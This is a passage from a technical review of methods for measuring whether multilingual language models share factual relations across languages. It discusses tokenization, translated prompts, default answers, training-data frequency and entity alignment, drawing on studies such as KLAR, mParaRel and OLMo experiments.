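Fierro and colleagues therefore count an output as evidence only if the two languages spell the relevant answer differently. This rule matters most for languages close to English. In their same-subject test with XGLM, it removes 40 of 324 Spanish pairs but only 2 of 218 Russian ones. In 51 of the remaining 284 Spanish pairs (18%), XGLM gave the Spanish answer to the English prompt's relation, such as "París". Counting all the removed pairs as successes would have raised the Spanish figure to 28% but left the Russian one at 65%.

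A word and its translation have to differ in the tokens that the researcher compares, not only in their spelling. A tokenizer might split "Berlin" into "Ber" and "lin" and "Berlín" into "Ber" and "lín", so a researcher who scores only the first token would be comparing the same token in both languages.

Shared spelling can also affect activations before the model produces an answer. "France" is the same word in English and French, so both prompts may have identical input vectors at that position. Some of the similarity in later layers could come from these identical inputs. Comparing English with Russian, which writes the name as "Франция", is a stricter test.

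### Vocabulary overlap, language family and script

Qi and colleagues argue that facts spread between languages mainly through shared subword tokens. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of tokens that occur in both by the number that occur in at least one. They correlated this overlap with RankC, their measure of how similarly a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages. The table shows the correlations for the 53-language version of BMLAMA.

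| Model | Token overlap in BMLAMA | Token overlap in other text | Language family | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-3b | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| mT5-large | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Token overlap predicts consistency much better than language family or similar syntax does. However, overlap can also raise RankC directly. If "Apple" and "Microsoft" are the same tokens in two languages, a model may rank the more frequent name higher in both without recalling anything about Steve Jobs.

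One of Qi and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem by using names spelled the same in every language. They edited BLOOM-3b's weights with an English sentence so that the model would place Steve Jobs at Microsoft instead of Apple. They then compared the model's scores for the two companies, scaled to add up to 1. Microsoft's share was 0.81 in English, 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, but only 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek. The other five edited facts followed the same pattern.

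Even with identical names, the new fact evidently did not transfer to Hungarian or Greek. But BLOOM was trained on Spanish and Vietnamese and not on Hungarian or Greek, so the difference may come from training rather than from word pieces.

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) used mLAMA to study script and language family. They replaced only the subject of each English sentence with its name in another language. For "Paris is the capital of", the prompt would begin with the Arabic or Tamil name for Paris. They then compared the model's predictions with those for the fully English sentence.

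Predictions agreed less for languages outside Europe, outside the Indo-European family or written in non-Latin scripts. Script mattered most in encoder-only and decoder-only models, while encoder-decoder models were less sensitive to all three factors.

XLM-V was slightly more consistent than XLM-R, a similar model, even though its languages share fewer word pieces because its vocabulary has 901,629 tokens instead of 250,002. This contradicts Qi and colleagues' account, in which overlap is the key to consistency. Ai and colleagues found that XLM-R's activations were more similar between languages in the early layers, probably because of shared scripts, but that this advantage didn't last to the final layers. Transliteration didn't improve consistency either.

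These experiments change the language of the subject but keep the relation in English, so they don't test whether languages share a relation. Fierro and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. The table shows how often their same-subject test gave answers like "París", which combine the relation from the English prompt with the language of the receiving prompt. The results come from the version of the experiment that includes EuroLLM, which has more pairs than the earlier version. Some XGLM figures differ considerably between the two versions, and the earlier figure for Spanish was 49%.

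| Receiving language | Script | XGLM | EuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 18% of 284 | 42% of 360 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 9% of 329 | 4% of 102 |
| Turkish | Latin | 36% of 77 | 57% of 102 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 65% of 216 | 62% of 415 |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 17% of 35 | 66% of 347 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 40% of 212 | 53% of 390 |
| Korean | Korean | 41% of 46 | 71% of 98 |

Across all languages tested, the share was 53% in EuroLLM and 30% in XGLM, down from 40% in the earlier version. In both models, these answers were more common in Russian, Arabic and Korean than in Spanish. Shared spelling may inflate agreement between answers, but it can't explain this difference. A relation from an English prompt can evidently work in a language with a different script.

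The lower Spanish figures don't necessarily mean that Spanish shares less with English than Russian does. The English activation may switch the output to English more easily when the prompt is in Latin script, before the model can answer in Spanish.

### First tokens and long answers

In Wang and colleagues' example, the Chinese names for South America and Antarctica share their first token. Suppose a test has 100 questions about continents, including ten whose answer is South America and ten whose answer is Antarctica. A vector that makes the model answer "South America" every time would score 10% if the whole answer has to match, but 20% if only the first token does.

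This error probably affects some languages more than others. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) measured how much of an answer its first token contains. With three common tokenizers, the first token of an English answer averaged 3.1 to 3.8 characters, and it was a single character for 20 to 31% of questions. In Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, it was a single character for 38 to 94% of questions. A correct first token is therefore often weaker evidence of a correct answer in these languages.

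First-token scoring can make transfer into such languages look better than it is, and can also affect which heads go into a function vector. In Chinese, a head that only promotes a common first character could rank highly in Todd and colleagues' procedure.

Scoring complete answers has the opposite weakness if the dataset lists only one form of each name. After "was born in", the correct Russian form of Stockholm is "Стокгольме", not the dictionary form "Стокгольм". In four Slavic languages, Semenov and Sennrich found that Llama-2-7B ranked the inflected form 6 to 8 places higher on average, even with mLAMA's templates. Requiring the dictionary form would therefore understate the model's knowledge and any transfer. First-token scoring often avoids this problem because the two forms usually begin the same way. A better solution is to score the complete answer and accept every correct form.

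Answers that split into more tokens also get lower total probabilities. According to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), the tokenizer of LLaMA 3.2 produces 1.24 tokens per word in English and 1.60 to 1.71 in Portuguese, French and Spanish. Tests of models with a separate tokenizer for each language showed that this splitting causes a significant part of the gap between languages. The extra tokens make a relation look weaker outside English unless researchers average the tokens' log-probabilities, as Kassner and colleagues did.

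Tokenization also affects the activations in ways unrelated to the colon at the end of KLAR's prompts. Manev left Korean out of the steering experiments partly because its token boundaries differ so much from those of English. If "France" is one token and its Korean name is three, the model has done a different amount of processing by the last token of each name. A low cosine between the activations at those two tokens may partly reflect this difference.

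### Prompts translated from English

Even a correct translation can keep traces of its original, which linguists call translationese. *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (2016) describes them as a statistical influence of the source language that needn't involve errors. In *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (2021), a classifier tried to identify the source language of machine-translated English texts. It was right more than 85% of the time when choosing between two languages for short texts from Microsoft's translator, and more than 99% of the time when given more than 1,000 words.

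Nearly all the datasets for relation vectors started in English, so their French prompts may resemble English more than ordinary French does. Suppose the English vector for the "capital of" relation is r + e + k, where r is the relation, e is the English language and k is the structure of the English sentence. A translated French prompt might give r + f + k, and one written by a French speaker r + f + n, where f is the French language and n is a French sentence structure. If all these parts are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine with the English vector is 2/3 for the translated prompt and 1/3 for the native one.

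A baseline with different relations removes this error only if all the templates share the same structure k. If each English template has its own structure, the French translation of the capital template will resemble the English capital template more than the English currency template, whether or not the model represents the relation the same way in both languages. Using several differently worded templates per relation, as KLAR does, should reduce the problem, but KLAR's non-English templates are all translated from English.

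No study seems to compare relation vectors from translated prompts with vectors from natively written ones. The available comparisons measure only models' answers. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that two models did no worse on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones in 43 languages. This is somewhat reassuring about machine translation, but human translations can contain translationese too.

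*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on a translated English knowledge test, MMLU, and on tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The rank correlation reached 0.89 for school and professional exams but was only 0.51 for facts about Sweden. The questions differed in content as well as wording, and the Swedish facts test was the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the results can't show how much translation itself mattered.

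*MSQA* (2026) argues that translated benchmarks inadvertently reward transfer between languages, since a model can often answer by retrieving a fact of English origin. Its 1,064 questions in 11 language groups come from local sources. They would be useful for testing knowledge, but comparing relation vectors requires the same facts expressed in each language.

One could get such data by giving French speakers only the triple (France, capital, Paris) and asking them to write a question without seeing the English one. If the vectors from these questions are as close to the English vectors as those from translated questions are, translationese isn't inflating the similarity. A language model would be a poor substitute for the French speakers. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that text written by multilingual models has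 features of translated text even when the models aren't translating, especially outside English.

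## How uneven knowledge across languages distorts the comparison

A model that names a country's capital correctly in English but not in Korean may represent the relation differently in the two languages, or it may never have learned the fact in Korean. Researchers can't easily rule out the second explanation. If they drop the facts that the model gets wrong, mostly well-known facts remain, but if they keep those facts, missing knowledge lowers every score in the weaker language.

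When a model lacks knowledge in one of two languages, the languages usually seem to share less than they do, but when it gives the same default answer in both, they seem to share more. Studies of training suggest that missing knowledge is a large part of the problem, because a model that learns a fact in one language often can't use it in another.

### Which facts to keep

When Fierro and colleagues kept only the facts that EuroLLM completed correctly, 2,332 remained in English, 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese. That is about eight Korean facts and one Japanese fact for each of mParaRel's 38 relations, too few to fit a linear map and test it on new facts.

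These counts depend on word order as well as EuroLLM's knowledge, because only templates that end with the answer work for a decoder-only model. mT5, which can use every template, got fewer facts right than EuroLLM in English (1,543) but more in Korean (630). Fierro and colleagues also counted a fact as correct if any one of its templates worked, which favours languages with many usable templates.

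A model can also know a fact but fail to produce it because the answer is several tokens long. In *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, mBERT got 16.9% of mLAMA right in Italian and 1.3% in Japanese. On single-token answers, it got about 15.3% right in both languages, although Japanese had only 126 such answers.

Keeping only the facts a model gets right in both languages can skew the sample toward famous facts. Suppose a dataset has 200 famous facts and 800 obscure ones. A model gets 95% of the famous facts and 60% of the obscure ones right in English, and 90% and 20% in French. If its errors in the two languages are independent within each group, 171 famous and 96 obscure facts pass the filter. Famous facts rise from 20% of the dataset to 64% of the filtered sample, so any vector or transfer rate computed from that sample mostly describes famous facts.

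A transfer rate is hard to interpret without a filter for facts the model can recall in the target language. Suppose a vector for the country-capital relation, extracted from English prompts, makes the model name the right capital in French prompts for 40 of 100 countries. If the model can name only 45 of these capitals in French under any conditions, the vector works almost as well as it could. If the model can name 90, the vector fails for 50 capitals that the model can name.

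One way around the dilemma is to report results separately for facts the model gets right in both languages, only in English, only in French, and in neither. The facts it gets right only in English are the most interesting for transfer, because an English vector might supply what the French prompt lacks. But some of the French failures will be due to the prompt's particular wording, and almost any change to the activations might fix them, so this comparison needs a random vector as a control.

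Fitting a map may not require the filter. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that maps fitted on examples the model got wrong worked as well as maps fitted only on correct ones. If this also holds outside English, researchers could fit maps in both languages on the same subjects and apply the filter only to the test facts.

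### Default answers

When a model doesn't know an answer, it often gives a common or plausible one. Kassner and colleagues gave mBERT the same triples in four languages and counted how often it gave each answer. The table shows the two most frequent answers, translated into English.

| Language | "X was created in" | "X has the position of" |
|---|---|---|
| English | Japan (170), Italy (56) | bishop (468), God (68) |
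| German | Germany (217), Japan (70) | economist (261), councillor (108) |
| Italian | Italy (167), Japan (92) | pastor (289), pope (138) |
| Dutch | Netherlands (172), Italy (50) | mayor (400), bishop (276) |

When asked for a country of origin in German, Italian or Dutch, mBERT most often answered with a country where people speak that language. Such differences in default answers lower the agreement between languages, even if the model processes the relation the same way in each.

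A shared default has the opposite effect. Suppose a dataset covers the continents of 100 places, with 60 in Europe, 20 in Asia and 20 in Africa. A vector that just makes the model answer "Europe" every time scores 60%. If it produces the French word for French prompts, the model gets the same 60 facts right in both languages, so the overlap between the two sets of correct facts is 1, the maximum.

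Gaps in the data can make this worse. If the Finnish version lacks names for many of the Asian and African places, and 80% of the remaining places are in Europe, the same vector scores 80% in Finnish and seems to work better there than in English.

A simple correction uses the share m of the most frequent answer:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

With m = 0.6, the vector that always triggers "Europe" scores 0, and one with 72% accuracy scores 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. Another option is to average the accuracies for each continent, which gives the "Europe" vector 33%.

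*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* includes a baseline of this kind for linear maps. Across 28 relations, the maps matched the model's own first token 53 to 56% of the time, depending on the model. Always choosing the model's most frequent token for the relation would have matched about 20% of the time. The maps therefore do more than repeat a default, but a rule that ignores the subject would still achieve over a third of their average score.

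The problem can be much greater in single relations. Merullo and colleagues dropped a relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They also preferred to judge maps by whether editing one subject's activation makes the model give another subject's answer, because a repeated token can inflate faithfulness.

Wrong answers can still contain evidence about the relation. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tested models with questions about invented subjects, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. One model answered "the United States". The more linear a relation was, the more often the models gave an answer instead of replying that they didn't know, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across 15 relations. For real subjects, 81% of the wrong answers were plausible for the relation, such as the wrong country for a question about countries.

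A model that names the wrong city when asked in Korean for a country's capital may lack the fact rather than the relation. Scoring whether an answer is the right type, as well as whether it is correct, would distinguish this error from an answer such as a year, though the right type is only coarse evidence that the model represents the relation.

### Rare facts and weak directions

Even when a model knows a relation's facts in two languages, the relation may be more linear in one because the training text in that language mentions those facts more often. Merullo and colleagues studied the effect of frequency using the English relations of Hernandez and colleagues. They counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, and fitted a map for each of 24 relations. They repeated this at eight points in training for the OLMo models.

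The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred correlated with the success rate of edits at 0.82. The frequencies of the subjects or objects alone were weaker predictors, at 0.66 and 0.59. The success rate averaged over 90% once the co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Relations that passed their model's threshold early in training already had good maps at that point, so the total amount of training can't explain the pattern.

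This is a correlation, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. There are also exceptions, such as stars and their constellations, which appeared together about 21 times on average. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A model can evidently know rare facts without having a good linear map for them, so equal accuracy in two languages doesn't guarantee equally good maps.

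If frequency has the same effect in other languages as in English, a weak relation direction in a language with little training text may result from scarce data rather than a different representation. This is an inference, since Merullo and colleagues tested only English relations.

Frequency counts could also help detect sharing between languages. Suppose a country and its capital appear together an average of 5,000 times in English text and 50 times in Swahili text. If the Swahili map is about as poor as the English maps for relations with 50 co-occurrences, the scarcity of Swahili examples is enough to explain its quality. If the Swahili map is much better, the English text has probably helped, which would be evidence that the languages share something.

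### How models acquire facts in several languages

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) extended the study of frequency to 12 languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B, which learned mostly from English text, on 1,197 KLAR facts from 12 relations. They estimated a fact's frequency in each language by counting the training documents that contain both its subject and its object. At the last checkpoint, the logarithm of this frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact.

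OLMo also recalled in English almost every fact it recalled in another language. This makes the overlap between two languages a poor measure of how much they share representations of relations. Suppose a model gets 80% of the facts right in English and 20% in Arabic, and all the Arabic ones are among the English ones. The overlap is then the ratio of the two accuracies, 20/80 or 0.25, whether or not the model represents the relations the same way in both languages.

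Liu and colleagues looked for transfer among facts that OLMo recalled despite their low frequency. For each language, they found the frequency threshold that best separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong. Below these thresholds, OLMo still recalled 209 facts in Arabic, 330 in Russian and 384 in Catalan, but only 7 in English. The researchers attribute these cases mainly to transfer from English.

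A serious alternative explanation is that the model guessed by giving default answers. It could often have guessed correctly, because many of these facts involved continents or religions, which have few possible answers. Liu and colleagues also found that the activations for these facts were closer to their English counterparts than those for rare facts the model got wrong. That fits transfer, but two prompts that lead to the same answer may have similar activations even if the answer is a guess. Counting how many of the recalled facts have the most common answer for their relation would help distinguish guessing from transfer.

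The thresholds range from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, but this doesn't mean that Arabic needs 290 times as much text. Many names have the same spelling in Spanish and English, so English documents add to the Spanish count. The best threshold also depends on how many facts the model knows. In a language where most answers are wrong, a rule with a high threshold does well because it nearly always predicts failure.

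Researchers can separate transfer from direct learning more reliably if they control the training text. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch and added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, in every combination. They then fitted the model's accuracy in language A as

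accuracy in A = α + β(A) × exposures in A + β(B) × exposures in B

and defined transfer from B to A as β(B)/β(A). If 100 English documents raise English accuracy by 10 points and 100 Arabic documents raise it by 0.1 points, the Arabic documents are worth 1% as much. Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't rise just because a model learns all facts better.

In models with 360 million parameters, transfer averaged 0.9% between English and Arabic and 1.9% between English and Russian across both directions. It reached 5.9% with seven billion parameters. Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, as if every word had a second spelling. Transfer between the copies was −2.6%, which they read as no transfer. Facts can therefore stay separate even when grammar, word order and culture are identical.

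This result concerns facts, not relations. A model could process "sells" the same way in English and Arabic and still fail to connect the Arabic form of "Cultramive" with what it learned about that name in English.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, reached a similar conclusion with real facts. They continued training a small English model on Persian text from which they had removed information about 500 facts. In the strictest version, they deleted every sentence that mentioned a fact's subject. They then tested whether the model could choose the right answer in Persian from five candidates, using templates written by a Persian speaker.

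Most facts the model had learned in English didn't transfer to Persian. Facts about Persian culture, whose subjects rarely appear in English text, hardly transferred at all. Accuracy was much higher when the wrong candidates were chosen at random. A model can match an Iranian name with an Iranian city without knowing where the person was born, but this doesn't help when all the candidates are Iranian cities.

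Both studies used models with at most seven billion parameters, and larger models may transfer more between languages. In Gaber and colleagues' experiments, scores rose with model size for natural languages but not for the two copies of English.

Even facts that a model knows in both languages may be only partly shared between the two. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) tested bilingual models on 461 to 697 such facts each, leaving out those whose answers are spelled the same in both languages. Switching off the neurons that mattered for a fact in one language harmed recall of that fact in the other language more than switching off neurons for a different fact did. The harm was generally much greater when the neurons had been identified in the language being tested. Limiting a comparison to facts that a model gets right in both languages therefore doesn't guarantee that those facts will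 appear to be shared.

### Do failures come from names or relations?

A model can also have learned a fact but fail to recognize its subject in another language. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with all 2,619 KLAR facts in 17 languages. Each model translated the subjects and objects between every pair of languages, with three examples in the prompt, and the paper compared these translations with the model's answers to the factual questions.

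They counted a fact's names as matched if the model translated the subject or the object correctly in at least one direction. They then added the English name in brackets after the subject, so that a Japanese question about France contained both "フランス" and "France" but was otherwise in Japanese. The table shows the largest model from each family.

| Model | Names matched | Fact correct in both languages | Accuracy with the original question | Accuracy with the English name added |
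|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Over 99% | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 52% | 65% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 24% | 43% | 56% |

The gap between the first two columns could partly reflect missing knowledge, because a fact also counts as a failure if the model doesn't know it in either language. Liu and colleagues leave missing knowledge outside the scope of their study. Their criterion for matching names is also lenient, since a model that can translate "Paris" but doesn't recognize the Japanese name for France still passes. So although the names nearly always match, the gap doesn't show that most failures lie in the relation.

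Adding the subject's English name removed about 23% of the errors in OLMo, 17% in Llama and 11% in Gemma. Because the relation stayed in the original language, these errors must have come from failure to recognize the subject, which especially affected OLMo, whose training was mostly in English. The remaining errors could come from the relation, the name of the answer or missing knowledge.

Language pairs with better name translation also had more facts correct in both languages. The correlation was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects in every model. Models would probably do badly on both tasks in a language with little training text, so the correlation doesn't show that better name translation causes correct recall.

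The missing counterpart is a question with the relation in English and the subject's name in Japanese. If putting the relation in English raised accuracy more than putting the name in English did, that would be evidence of a problem with the relation.

### When languages prefer different answers

Some relations have no single correct answer that two languages should share. This is probably one reason why the answer distributions Manev compared differed far more between languages for occupations than for capitals. Each distribution came from only ten sampled answers per question, at each of two randomness settings.

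Suppose a performer is both a singer and an actor. In English, the model outputs "singer" eight times out of ten and "actor" twice, while in Spanish the proportions are reversed. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, with logarithms to base 2, is 0.53. If the dataset lists only "singer", accuracy is 80% in English and 20% in Spanish. The lower Spanish score looks like missing knowledge, although every answer was correct.

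Part of the difference between relations may be sampling noise. If a model always names the same capital, any two sets of ten answers are identical. If it chooses evenly among five occupations, two sets of ten answers in the same language would be roughly 0.3 to 0.4 apart on average, depending on the base of the logarithm. Real answers are usually less evenly spread, so the noise is probably smaller. Comparing two sets of English answers would show how much of the distance for occupations is due to noise rather than language. Noise is less likely to explain why Bulgarian and Korean are further apart than Spanish and Swedish.

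Manev also tested whether a model can give the answers it prefers in another language when it is asked in English. Gemma 3 12B was told to answer English questions from the perspective of a typical person from Germany. On one set of subjects whose English and German answers had differed, this reduced the distance to the German answers from 0.52 to 0.40. A similar instruction for Bulgaria reduced the corresponding distance from 0.58 to 0.49. Some of the difference between languages therefore comes from which answer the model selects, not from what it knows.

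The relation vectors for English and German occupation prompts could have a low cosine similarity because the model gives a different answer in each language. Comparing activations from before the model starts to extract the object should reduce this problem. Transfer experiments need a dataset that lists every valid answer in both languages.

### Remedies and their limits

A matched fact set such as KLAR contains the same triples in both languages, so missing translations can't cause differences between them. But matching doesn't make the model equally familiar with those triples in both languages, because a fact usually appears more often in English text than in Korean text.

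Matching facts by frequency addresses this, but it conflicts with using parallel facts. If countries and capitals appear together 5,000 times in English and 50 times in Korean, a researcher who wants equal frequencies has to compare facts about capitals in Korean with rarer facts in English, so the facts differ as well as the language. The researcher could instead keep the parallel facts and adjust for frequency statistically, but this requires access to the training data, as with OLMo, and enough facts at similar frequencies in both languages. Adding invented facts to the training text, as Gaber and colleagues did, controls both the facts and their frequency but requires training a new model for each experiment.

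The majority-answer baseline takes much less work. It should be computed separately for each language and after any filtering, because filtering can change which answer is most common. However, it only detects models that repeat a single answer. A model that guesses a city from the origin of a person's name would beat the baseline without knowing any birthplaces. Wrong candidates from the same country as the correct one, like those of Oji and colleagues, test for such guesses better.

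Reporting results separately for each relation keeps capitals or continents from dominating the average, but makes each result less precise. With KLAR's 35 birthplaces, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points, even if the model knows every fact. A ten-point difference between French and Korean on birthplaces would therefore be weak evidence that the model represents the relation differently in the two languages.
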